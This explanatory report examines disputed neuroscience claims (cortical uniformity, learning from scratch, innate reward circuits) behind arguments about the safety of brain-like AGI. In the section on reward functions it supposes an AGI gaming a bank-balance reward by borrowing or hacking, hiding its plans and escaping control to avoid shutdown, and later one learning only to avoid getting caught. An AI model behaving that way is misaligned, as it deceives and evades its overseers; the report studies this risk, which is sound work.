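# Contested neuroscience hypotheses behind safety claims about brain-like AGI

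## What is brain-like AGI, and why would its safety depend on neuroscience?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses learning and reasoning principles similar to the human brain's. Some AI safety researchers argue about how such a system would acquire its goals, and because its design would follow the brain, much of their argument is about neuroscience. They take positions on whether a newborn's cortex does anything useful, where hunger and affection come from, and what the chemical messenger dopamine signals. Neuroscientists have not settled any of these questions.

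Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed test. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, describes it as the aim of building systems that understand, reason and learn as humans do. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman made a similar claim about the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Neither man gave a definition or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The arguments about brain-like AGI use the term in a demanding sense. Their main author is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety as a research fellow at Astera. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), he says that a brain-like algorithm is by definition capable of every intelligent behavior that people and societies are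 capable of. His example is founding a company and growing it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, without human intervention.

Alignment means getting an AI to try to do what its designers intend. The definition doesn't cover how well the AI does it, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. Byrnes worries most about AIs that are skilled but misaligned, because more skill makes their accidents worse.

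The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write a learning algorithm and a rule for assigning reward. The system's goals would emerge from the two over a long period of training, whereas programmers can write the goals of ordinary software directly. The human brain is the only working example of this process, so on this view, how far designers could choose an AGI's goals depends on how the process works in people.

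Developers first train the language models behind today's chatbots to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Those predictions then serve directly as the model's output, so it behaves like the writers it imitates. Nothing in biology quite matches this, since a person who can guess the end of a friend's sentence does not automatically say it. Byrnes attributes most of what language models can do to such imitation. A brain-like AGI would also learn to predict its surroundings, but it would act on whatever it expected to be rewarding, and it would keep learning for as long as it ran. Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, observes in an essay for *Asterisk* magazine that a language model's store of knowledge stays fixed once training ends. The contrast is weaker for the leading models of 2026 than for a pure imitator of text. According to the second International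 AI Safety Report, excerpted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and reinforcement learning is prominent among them.

Marblestone writes that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes bets that they will not be enough. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time.

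### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from reward, a signal that scores how well things are going. Suppose Ana has just moved to a new town and needs somewhere to eat lunch.

Ana's reward function is the rule that assigns the reward. Roughly, it might reward food, reward it more when she is hungry, and penalize a burnt tongue. Ana did not choose this rule, and it contains nothing about restaurants. Byrnes calls its components innate drives, and other authors call them primary rewards.

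Her value estimate is a learned prediction of how much reward something will bring. On the first day she expects little of the noodle bar, say 4 on an arbitrary scale, and the meal turns out to be worth 8. The difference of 4 is a reward prediction error. A simple learner corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of each error:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

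With a learning rate of one half, Ana's estimate rises from 4 to 6 after the first lunch and to 7 after the second. Once it reaches 8, the meal no longer surprises her and learning stops. An algorithm can apply the same kind of correction at every step on the way to the meal, comparing each moment's estimate with the next. Value then spreads backwards from the food to the smell at the door, and then to the street corner, which begins to look promising to her too.

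Her world-model is everything else she has learned about the town: the noodle bar closes on Mondays, the number 9 bus crosses the river, the café by the station is slow. Model-based planning means using that knowledge to imagine the results of actions before taking them. On Monday Ana thinks of the noodle bar, remembers that it is closed, and goes to the café instead. A learner with value estimates but no world-model would walk to the locked door, and would keep doing so until enough failed trips had lowered its estimate for the noodle bar. Model-based reinforcement learning combines value estimates with planning, and Byrnes argues that the brain uses some version of it that nobody has yet worked out.

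Ana may also decide to eat cheaply this month to clear a debt, even though debt appears nowhere in her reward function. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) describes explicit goals like this as the result of a complicated interaction between innate drives and learned knowledge. Much of the safety debate concerns that interaction, because an AGI's designers would write the reward function but face the consequences of the explicit goals.

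### The parts of the brain

Eight brain structures come up repeatedly. The table lists their textbook roles, which few neuroscientists would dispute at this level of detail.

| Structure | Where it is | Commonly accepted role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cortex | The folded outer sheet | Perception, language, planning and voluntary movement |
| Striatum | Deep beneath the cortex | Selecting actions and forming habits |
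| Cerebellum | At the back, under the cortex | Coordinating and timing movement, with some part in thought |
| Amygdala | Inside each temporal lobe, behind the temples | Attaching emotional importance to things, above all in learned fear |
| Hypothalamus | At the base of the brain | Regulating hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones; driving sexual and aggressive behavior |
| Brainstem | Between the brain and the spinal cord | Breathing, heartbeat, wakefulness and many reflexes |
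| Superior colliculus | On the upper back surface of the brainstem | Turning the eyes and head towards sudden sights and sounds |
| Midbrain dopamine neurons | In the upper brainstem | Releasing dopamine into the striatum and cortex, which affects learning, motivation and movement |

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes sorts these structures by whether they learn from scratch. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs start out useless to the animal and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) compares such a part to an artificial neural network whose connection strengths begin at random values. The network produces garbage at first, although its designers have already fixed its learning rule and large-scale wiring. Byrnes accepts that the brain also has innate learning rules and large-scale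 wiring, so he is not claiming that a newborn's mind is a blank slate.

He calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex (including the hippocampus, which handles memory), the striatum, the cerebellum and the amygdala, and by his estimate makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome builds its circuits more or less ready for use, and experience can adjust them only in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts the fights a mouse wins and makes frequent winners more aggressive.

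These percentages combine measurements of brain volume with a judgment that all of the tissue measured learns from scratch. The cortex and striatum together fill about 80% of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%, so "over 90%" is a round figure. If the cortex turned out to be partly trained by evolution, these regions would still take up the same volume, but that volume would no longer be the share of the brain that learns from scratch. Byrnes also finds it suggestive that the telencephalon, a division of the brain that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. That pattern fits his view that flexible intelligence needs a great deal of learning tissue, though we can't tell from size alone whether the tissue starts out untrained.

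In this picture, some circuits in the Steering Subsystem produce behavior directly. Mice, for example, apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run, which makes sense because a single mistake can be fatal. Other circuits send training signals, including reward, to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why people and squirrels learn such different things with broadly similar cortex. In his deliberately oversimplified version, the human brainstem rewards high social status, while the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

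Both kinds of work need sensory information, and Byrnes argues that the cortex cannot supply it in a usable form. The visual cortex may learn to represent an expanding dark shape overhead, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, so it cannot wire them to an escape circuit. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own visual processing, which Byrnes attributes to the superior colliculus.

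The same reasoning makes it hard to explain how people learn to care about things like a debt, a colleague or a noodle bar, which no innate circuit can recognize. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, connect such things to innate reactions. He calls these circuits Thought Assessors, and each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction from the current thought. When Ana pictures the noodle bar, one Thought Assessor predicts a savory taste, and the Steering Subsystem can respond to that prediction without any representation of restaurants.

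This division may remind readers of the "lizard brain" from Paul MacLean's triune brain theory, popular in the 1960s and 1970s, which described a reptilian brain with an emotional one above it and a newer, rational one on top. Byrnes admits the resemblance but calls the theory rubbish. He argues that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simpler versions of both subsystems, and that the two have grown more elaborate together since.

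### The other authors and the four disputed hypotheses

Byrnes began his series in early 2022 and last revised the whole series in January 2026. He argues that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. He also argues that nobody yet knows what to write in the corresponding part of an AGI's code to keep the AGI from being indifferent to human welfare.

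Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, which the host of the podcast AXRP (2023) described as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. They argue that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that are built up by reward events and activated in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, gives an example. When a friend smiles, the person's reward circuitry fires, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, a friendship shard forms that affects later choices.

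Marblestone thinks that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, and that learning how they work may be the most useful thing neuroscience can still offer AI. He has held a version of this view since 2016. He endorses the two-subsystem picture but calls it "far from validated in its details".

Jeff Hawkins, who wrote *A Thousand Brains*, also divides the brain in two, and Byrnes credits Hawkins's writings with leading him towards his own version. Hawkins says that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, learns a model of the world that has no goals of its own, and he uses this claim to argue against the risk of catastrophic AGI accidents. Byrnes replies that a working AGI would also need a Steering Subsystem, and that the danger depends on what its builders put in it.

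Four hypotheses about the brain recur in these arguments:

- Every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, a claim known as cortical uniformity.
- The cortex learns from scratch, as do the striatum and the cerebellum.
- Genetically specified circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the reward function behind all human goals.
- The midbrain dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, and the brain learns from those signals.

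Some of the hypotheses support one another, but one can be false while others are true. For example, Byrnes says the cortex could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 different places and still learn from scratch. In that case, cortical uniformity would be false, but his division of the brain into two subsystems would still hold.

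## Which safety conclusions rest on which claims about the brain?

Five arguments about brain-like AGI draw on the disputed neuroscience. Byrnes makes four of them, and Pope and Turner make the fifth. They wrote in running prose, so the numbered premises are reconstructions. The label after each premise is "neuroscience" for claims about how brains work, "engineering" for claims about what people could build and how it would behave, or "forecast" for claims about what people will do or discover.

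### Goals and unlabeled concepts

Suppose programmers want an AGI to care about human welfare. A trained AGI would probably have some concept of human welfare in its world-model, because the concept helps to predict what people do. The programmers still have to find it and attach a goal to it.

1. The cortex learns its world-model from scratch, so nothing settles in advance which neurons will represent which concept. (Neuroscience)
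2. A brain-like AGI would learn its world-model in the same way, and the entries would carry no labels. (Engineering)
3. Programmers write the reward function before the concepts exist, so the code cannot refer to them directly. (Engineering)
4. Programmers will not manage to find the right entries afterwards and keep track of them. (Forecast)

Conclusion: programmers cannot make an AGI care about human welfare simply by pointing its goal at that concept.

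The genome has the same problem with the visual cortex, so Byrnes thinks a mouse needs a separate bird detector in its brainstem.

Premise 4 concerns interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network represent. Byrnes supports research on it but gives four reasons not to rely on it. Some knowledge, such as the habits of a charismatic salesperson, may be hard to describe. A world-model could have millions of entries, each needing careful study. The AGI would keep learning, so any analysis would go out of date. A company that kept pausing its AGI to repeat the analysis might lose to a competitor that didn't. The last three are problems of time and cost, which better tools could reduce.

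An engineer could reach the same conclusion without neuroscience, since an artificial network that starts from random weights has unlabeled concepts. Premise 1 also implies that copying the brain more closely would not help. If the cortex did have built-in concepts in known places, designers might copy those too.

### Intelligence without human motives

1. Innate circuits outside the cortex supply the drives behind all human goals. (Neuroscience)
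2. General intelligence does not require the human social drives. (Neuroscience)
3. Programmers can give an AGI any reward function they like, including ones unlike anything in an animal, and still get a capable system. (Engineering)
4. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would reliably keep an AGI under control. (Engineering)
5. Developers will take the quickest route to a working AGI and leave out any human drives it can do without. (Forecast)

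Conclusion: by default, a brain-like AGI will have non-human goals, and it will become dangerous once it is capable enough.

To support this, Byrnes's *Two subsystems* sorts the innate drives that an AGI could have into three categories.

Category A contains whatever the AGI needs in order to become intelligent at all. Byrnes's main candidate is curiosity, which helped reinforcement learners beat the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system that knows nothing needs a drive to explore. Later it can seek information because it has learned that information is useful, so programmers could probably switch the drive off. Curiosity might not be enough, since a system driven only by curiosity could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes suggests adding a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology. He notes that the human brainstem seems to direct newborns'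 attention to faces and speech. He is unsure what else belongs in this category.

Category B contains everything else that evolution gave people, including hunger, disgust, awe, the fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and the sense of fairness. Byrnes puts the social instincts here because some people who seem to lack many of them, such as high-functioning sociopaths, are clearly intelligent.

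Category C contains every other drive that a programmer might invent. Byrnes's example is a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account. Rewarding an AI when the balance rises is an obvious way to make it earn money, and at first this would work, because a weak system could raise the balance only in ways its programmers had more or less foreseen. A more competent system might discover that it could also raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. It might then hide its plans and try to escape human control, because programmers who noticed the plans would shut it down. The reward function would not have changed, and the early successes would have given the programmers no warning.

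Category C could also include safer drives, such as a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to write that one. Byrnes expects developers to combine a copy of the brain's learning algorithms with drives from category A and easy, dangerous ones from category C. He expects them to turn to category B only after they have a working AGI, when there might be little time left.

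Pope objects to the orthogonality thesis, the general idea behind premise 3, which holds that an intelligent system can have almost any goal. He told AXRP that people had arrived at it by introspection and by ways of thinking that failed to predict deep learning. Developers trained GPT-4 to minimize prediction errors, for instance, but it did not acquire that goal. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why introspection would mislead us if the brain works much like deep learning. Pope replied that GPT-4 is bad at introspection too, and that people who introspect see what they have learned, not the process that taught them.

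This objection makes it doubtful that programmers could choose an AGI's goals precisely. It weakens the conclusion less, because an AGI that fails to acquire the intended goal might acquire some other non-human goal. Byrnes also expects learned goals to differ from the reward function, and thinks the differences will generally make things worse.

### Hawkins's opposite conclusion

Hawkins starts from much of the same neuroscience and argues against the risk of catastrophic AGI accidents. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which Byrnes admits may be a bit mean, Hawkins argues that the cortex by itself is as harmless as a map on a table, and that greed and the urge for self-preservation come from older parts of the brain. Hawkins is trying to copy the cortex and not those older parts, so, on this argument, his work gives no cause for alarm.

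Byrnes replies that nobody would ever build a cortex without drives. With no reward to pursue, a reinforcement learner has no basis for choosing one action over another. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. According to Byrnes, Hawkins also expects an eventual AGI to have a part that supplies its motives, but takes little interest in how to design it.

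Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals of its own. Elsewhere he identifies "we" with that model, and says we imagine a better future while trapped in a body largely under the control of the old brain, "an ignorant brute". But a model without goals would not want a better future. Byrnes suspects Hawkins of assuming that admirable motives, such as the wish to understand the universe, come from the cortex and that only hunger and lust come from the old brain. Byrnes thinks all of these motives come from the Steering Subsystem.

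Evidence about the brain could settle where admirable motives come from, but not the larger disagreement about what developers will attach to an artificial cortex.

### Copying human kindness

Byrnes's hope for a solution starts from the same claim about innate drives as his pessimism.

1. Compassion and the wish to follow norms come ultimately from innate reward circuits. (Neuroscience)
2. Those circuits are simple enough for researchers to work out. (Neuroscience)
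3. An AGI with a similar learning algorithm would respond to a similar reward function in a similar way. (Engineering)
4. Researchers will finish this work in time, and developers will use it. (Forecast)

Conclusion: people could build a brain-like AGI that cares about them for their own sake.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes illustrates premise 1 with a man called Ahmed standing in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that people who join the queue get ice cream, and joins it only if he already likes ice cream. The facts he learns, including what Ahmed wants, give him no new motive. Most observers also feel a little sorry for Ahmed, look down on him, or want to fit in, and Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives. An AGI without such drives could understand people very well and still treat them as one more complex mechanism to exploit.

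Premise 2 is much less secure. Byrnes thinks the genome builds compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, but nobody has written that code. In *Two subsystems* he acknowledges that the real circuitry may be "a frightfully complicated mess".

Premise 3 also has a hidden difficulty. Rewarding an AGI whenever it behaves kindly, the obvious way to make it kind, cannot distinguish an AGI that avoids doing harm from one that avoids getting caught. Byrnes expects a powerful learner to become the second kind. He argues that the brain's social rewards depend on more than outward behavior, and calls such reward functions "non-behaviorist". Researchers would have to discover what else the brain's social rewards depend on, and they have hardly begun.

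*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted discussion of a similar proposal, that researchers should find out why people trust certain others and use the answer in AI. One participant objected that nobody would choose children or chimpanzees to supervise an AI, so early or evolved social behavior must differ greatly from the kind of trustworthiness that matters. Byrnes could answer that innate rewards are only the start of a long process of learning, but then developers would have to get the learning right as well as copy the rewards.

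If premise 1 is false, an AGI might become kind without any special circuits, which would remove one reason for pessimism. Byrnes would also have no such circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem to copy.

### A simple algorithm and an abrupt arrival

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is about how suddenly brain-like AGI could appear.

1. The whole cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm, which starts from a random state and accounts for most of human intelligence. (Neuroscience)
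2. Ordinary computer hardware could run that algorithm, and train it too. (Engineering)
3. A program of this kind would need little further work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. (Engineering)
4. Researchers will discover the algorithm. (Forecast)

Conclusion: brain-like AGI could arrive abruptly and need only modest computing power.

Byrnes's own wording is a little softer than "one simple algorithm". He calls the cortex "(more-or-less) a uniform randomly-initialized learning algorithm" and expects researchers to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. There are dozens of theories about what the layers do, and they contradict one another.

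He also offers a fallback argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet that one design was enough for people to develop farming, science and rockets. This argument limits how complicated the design can be, but it does not show that the design is simple enough for a small team to reconstruct quickly, so the conclusion still depends heavily on uniformity.

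For premise 2, Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI and run it at human speed. Training would use about a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using to train language models in 2022, and might take a couple of weeks with more hardware working in parallel. He bases this guess largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, so premise 2 is also partly a neuroscience premise.

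Premise 3 depends on the difference between imitation and learning from scratch. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate what people write. Byrnes compares a brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which started from random play. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far beyond that took very little extra work. He therefore estimates that going from a brain-like system's first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, implies millions of person-years for the same step, by his reading. He expects the step to take at most two calendar years, and it might even happen within a single training run.

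If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once they knew how, and governments would gain little by watching the largest data centers.

A LessWrong commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that neuroscience is an old field and has not found a core algorithm, if one exists. Another commenter replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the necessary experiments. Even if a simple core algorithm exists, it could take a long time to make useful. A short guide could explain the central design of a language model, but developers spent years turning that design into today's systems.

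Byrnes responds to such doubts by arguing that people can take decades to find an idea that looks simple afterwards. One of his examples is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers until Judea Pearl and others set out a simple framework. He expects people to find the brain's algorithm too, using language models as ordinary research aids, like a programming library. If language models did much of the search instead, brain-like AGI might come sooner, but it would arrive in a world that already had very capable AI.

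### Growing values from simple rewards

Shard theory starts from several of the same claims about the brain and reaches a more hopeful conclusion.

1. The cortex starts life mostly untrained, and the genome cannot write complex values into it. (Neuroscience)
2. Crude innate reward circuits, together with experience, reliably produce human values. (Neuroscience)
3. Moderate changes to those rewards would still produce acceptable values. (Neuroscience)
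4. AI training resembles human learning closely enough to produce values in the same way. (Engineering)
5. Developers will continue to build AI with methods like the present ones. (Forecast)

Conclusion: training might give an AI broadly human values even if nobody can specify those values in full.

Pope explained the appeal of this approach on AXRP by comparing two ways to copy a painting. A photograph records the colors more exactly than a human copyist could. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, a hand-painted copy keeps at least some of it, while a photograph loses it all. Because we do not have a complete list of what matters in human values, Pope would repeat the process that produced them, in the hope of reproducing features that nobody thought to list. Filan pointed out that a camera is easier to control than a painter. Pope answered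 that the comparison fails there because nobody has a working alternative to deep learning.

He defends premise 4 by arguing that brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs what they have learned. CHAI likewise describes shard theory as starting from reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. *Shard Theory: An Overview* applies shard theory to both people and artificial reinforcement learners. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a prominent AI pessimist, Pope writes that human value formation is "not that complex" and works on principles close to those of deep learning.

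A discussion of Pope's essay *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values* contains a thought experiment for premise 3. In it, another version of you grew up with the innate rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. The two of you would have different tastes but would probably get along and could strike bargains. On this view, human values are a compromise among many fairly simple circuits, and the compromise survives if some circuits become stronger or weaker.

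A fondness for spiders does not make anyone cruel, so this example is an easy case for premise 3. Losing the reward for other people's happiness could matter far more, and the case of sociopaths in Byrnes's second argument suggests that it does. Premise 3 may therefore be true of most innate rewards but not of the few that matter most for safety.

Byrnes also rejects premise 4 for brain-like AGI. He agrees that the language models of 2025 mostly seemed nice, but credits this to their imitation of human text, after which reinforcement learning made relatively small adjustments. In a brain-like AGI, reinforcement learning would have to build all the behavior, and the AGI would not imitate people unless its reward function made them worth copying. This dispute is mainly about engineering, and it also affects today's systems. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, language models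 fit Pope's description less closely than they did in 2023.

### How far each argument depends on each hypothesis

In the table, "strong" means that the argument as stated fails, or loses most of its force, if the hypothesis is false. "Weak" means that the hypothesis helps but the argument could still hold without it. These ratings are judgments about the arguments, and a conclusion can still be true for other reasons if the argument for it fails.

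| Argument | Cortical uniformity | The cortex learns from scratch | Innate circuits supply the reward function | Dopamine signals reward prediction errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers cannot point a goal at an unlabeled concept | None: many different learning algorithms would also leave concepts unlabeled | Strong: designers might copy built-in concepts whose locations they knew | None: the concepts are hard to find whatever supplies the reward | None: the argument is about locating knowledge, not about how reward trains it |
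| A capable AGI will have non-human goals by default | None: motives could be separate from many algorithms as easily as from one | Weak: a cortex with built-in knowledge could still get its motives from elsewhere | Strong: if the cortex had human motives of its own, a copy might share them | Weak: some signal must turn rewards into goals, but it need not be this one |
| Researchers could copy human kindness | None: the circuits to copy are outside the cortex | Weak: built-in social knowledge would give researchers more to copy | Strong: without these circuits, Byrnes's plan has nothing to copy | Weak: engineers could train the AGI with a different signal |
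| Brain-like AGI could arrive abruptly and run cheaply | Strong: researchers might otherwise have many algorithms to find | Strong: if evolution did part of the training, a lifetime of learning understates the cost | Weak: the AGI needs only the drives necessary for intelligence | None: the algorithm could be simple and cheap whatever dopamine signals |
| Training might grow human values in an AI | Weak: a uniform cortex looks more like a general-purpose artificial network | Strong: training might not regrow values that evolution had built in | Strong: rewards from these circuits start the process | Weak: reward must strengthen the thoughts that led to it, but another signal could do this |

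## Does the whole cortex run one algorithm?

The hypothesis goes back to the American physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the mid-1950s he recorded from neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of touch. When he sampled sideways, the response changed abruptly about every half millimeter. He called each vertical group a cortical column.

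In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex performs the same basic operation everywhere. Jeff Hawkins later summarized the argument in a passage that the LessWrong post *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes at length. The regions that handle hearing, touch, muscle control and language all look alike. Mountcastle concluded that an area becomes visual or motor because of its connections to the rest of the nervous system, not because its tissue works differently.

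If he was right, researchers who worked out one area would have worked out most of the cortex. Byrnes's argument that brain-like AGI could arrive abruptly depends on something close to this. He also counts uniformity as a reason to think the cortex learns from scratch.

### From columns to the canonical microcircuit

The column has not held up well as the cortex's repeating unit. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe three problems that remain after seventy years of improving methods. First, stained tissue has no visible boundaries between columns. Mountcastle later suggested that the real units were much narrower "minicolumns", but about 90% of the synapses (the junctions between neurons) connect to cells more than a tenth of a millimeter outside the minicolumn. Second, many areas lack columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, a map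 of a sound feature often appears in one layer but not the next. Third, columns vary between animals that seem to see equally well. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys that anatomists examined had no columns separating the input from the two eyes.

One prominent replacement is the canonical microcircuit, a pattern of connections with no fixed size or edges. Its proponents derived it from recordings and staining in the visual cortex of cats. The layers are numbered from the surface down, and layer 1 contains few cell bodies. When a cat sees the edge of a table, the signal takes roughly this route:

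1. The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, passes the signal from the eye to layer 4. The signal is weak. It reaches both excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, and inhibitory neurons, which quiet them.
2. Layer 4 sends the signal up to layers 2 and 3.
3. Layers 2 and 3 exchange signals with layer 5, in loops that can strengthen a weak input.
4. Layer 5 sends signals down to layer 6 and out of the cortex to deeper structures.

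The neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin suggested that the heart of this circuit is a competition called soft winner-take-all. Groups of neurons excite themselves and inhibit one another, so the group with the strongest input gains at the expense of the rest. For two groups with inputs x₁ and x₂, a simple version is:

output of group 1 = x₁ⁿ / (x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ)

Suppose the inputs are 6 and 3. If n is 1, the first group gets 67% of the total output, in proportion to its input. If n is 2, it gets 80%, and if n is 8, it gets more than 99%.

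Other researchers think the circuit makes predictions. In predictive coding, each level of the cortex receives predictions from the level above, compares them with the signals from below, and adjusts. *How uniform is the neocortex?* cites evidence for this in the visual and auditory cortex, but has only a theoretical account for the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning.

Proponents of the canonical microcircuit assume that the same wiring recurs across cortical areas and species. Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether all mammals share this wiring.

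### Anatomy, learning and computation

People who call the cortex uniform may mean any of three things:

- Similar anatomy: every area has roughly the same layers, cell types and wiring.
- Similar learning rule: the synapses in every area change in the same way in response to activity.
- Similar computation: every area, once it has learned, does the same thing to its input.

The ideas of a canonical circuit and a canonical learning rule are easy to conflate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, mentioned the difference in a 2014 talk, *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, and said he would mostly treat them as one view.

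A system can have uniform anatomy and a uniform learning rule without uniform computation. A large language model, for example, consists of many copies of one kind of layer, and a single rule adjusts all of them during training, but the trained layers do different things because they have learned different things. Marcus compares the cortex to a programmable chip whose blocks all look alike. An engineer can set one block to add numbers and another to process a signal, and nobody could tell from the layout which was which.

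Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that areas of the cortex share a learning algorithm. He expects a trained visual cortex and a trained language area to contain very different knowledge, which would not weaken his argument. Similar anatomy supports it only by suggesting that the learning algorithm might be similar too.

### The rewired ferrets

The best-known evidence for a shared learning rule comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory. Normally, signals from the eye and the ear pass through different parts of the thalamus on their way to the visual and auditory cortex. Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from the eye through the auditory part.

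The experimenters operated on newborn ferrets, before fibers from the thalamus had grown into the cortex. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the method. The surgeon damages the upper layers of the superior colliculus, one of the eye's usual targets, and cuts the tract that carries sound to the thalamus, but does not touch the wiring of the cortex. Fibers from the eye then grow into the auditory region of the thalamus, which has lost its usual input.

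When the ferrets grew up, patches of neurons in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles. The patches formed a map much like the one in a normal visual cortex, as Makin and Krakauer (2023) recount in *Against cortical reorganisation*. The sideways connections within the auditory cortex also came to resemble those of visual cortex.

Sur's group then tested whether ferrets could use the rewired cortex by training rewired animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognized the lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway through the thalamus. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, performance with lights collapsed but performance with sounds did not, so the rewired cortex was evidently helping the animals respond to the lights.

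It is less clear how well the ferrets' auditory cortex worked as visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer point out that noticing a light does not require a map of line angles, so this test cannot show that the ferrets used the map. Sur's group concluded only that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations" whichever sense the input comes from. Marcus and two colleagues add in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) that the resulting vision had defects and that the input only partly restructured the auditory cortex, which kept some of its original properties.

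They also note that vision and hearing are an easy pair, because both cortical areas are primary sensory areas, which might well share a method for finding patterns. Sending visual input to the prefrontal cortex would be a harder test, and as of 2014 they knew of no published report of anyone doing this successfully. Marcus said in his talk that he had emailed Sur to ask whether the laboratory had tried other areas, and Sur answered that it hadn't tried very hard. Marcus took this as a hint that it is difficult, but Sur could have given the same answer if the laboratory had simply been busy with other work.

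Even the ferret results have a rival explanation. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares cortical tissue to stem cells, which start out alike and then specialize according to their surroundings. The genome might contain separate programs for visual and auditory cortex, and visual input might switch on the visual one. In that case, a rewired ferret's auditory cortex would develop a map of angles without a general learning rule.

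Evidence from skills that evolution did not prepare people for would count against this explanation. Some blind people learn to navigate by echoes or to read Braille, and their visual cortex takes part. The post treats this as a sign that cortical tissue is general-purpose. Makin and Krakauer disagree, because much of the cortex receives input from several senses in everyone. They think that losing one sense strengthens existing connections, and that the area keeps performing its original kind of computation. But a computation that works equally well on touch, sound and sight is already fairly general. Their argument is stronger against the idea that any area can learn anything than against the idea that neighboring areas have a lot in common.

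### How alike is the tissue?

Marcus argues against uniformity but admits that the anatomy surprised him. As a student he expected Broca's area, which is important for speech, to have custom-built circuits, but under a microscope it looks much like the rest of the cortex.

He also discusses a 2012 study by Sean Hill, Henry Markram and colleagues, who tested how well the types of neuron in a piece of cortex predict the connections between them. By his account, they could predict about 75% of the variation in connections from one rodent to another. All the tissue came from the area for touch, so the result shows only that one animal's touch cortex resembles another's. To support uniformity, a study would have to use data from touch cortex to predict the connections in prefrontal cortex.

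Byrnes points out that some parts of the cortex, including the hippocampus, have about three layers, while the neocortex has six. The two kinds grade into each other through intermediate tissue, which suggests to him that they are versions of one design. That seems a reasonable reading of the anatomy. But a bird's wing and a human arm are also versions of one design, and Marcus uses that comparison to argue that evolution adds new parts, such as feathers, as well as changing proportions.

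### Ten candidate computations

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) argued against a single cortical circuit. They wrote that after almost forty years of searching, neuroscientists had not agreed on whether such a circuit existed, let alone what it did. They proposed that the cortex contains many different building blocks, like the basic instructions of a microprocessor.

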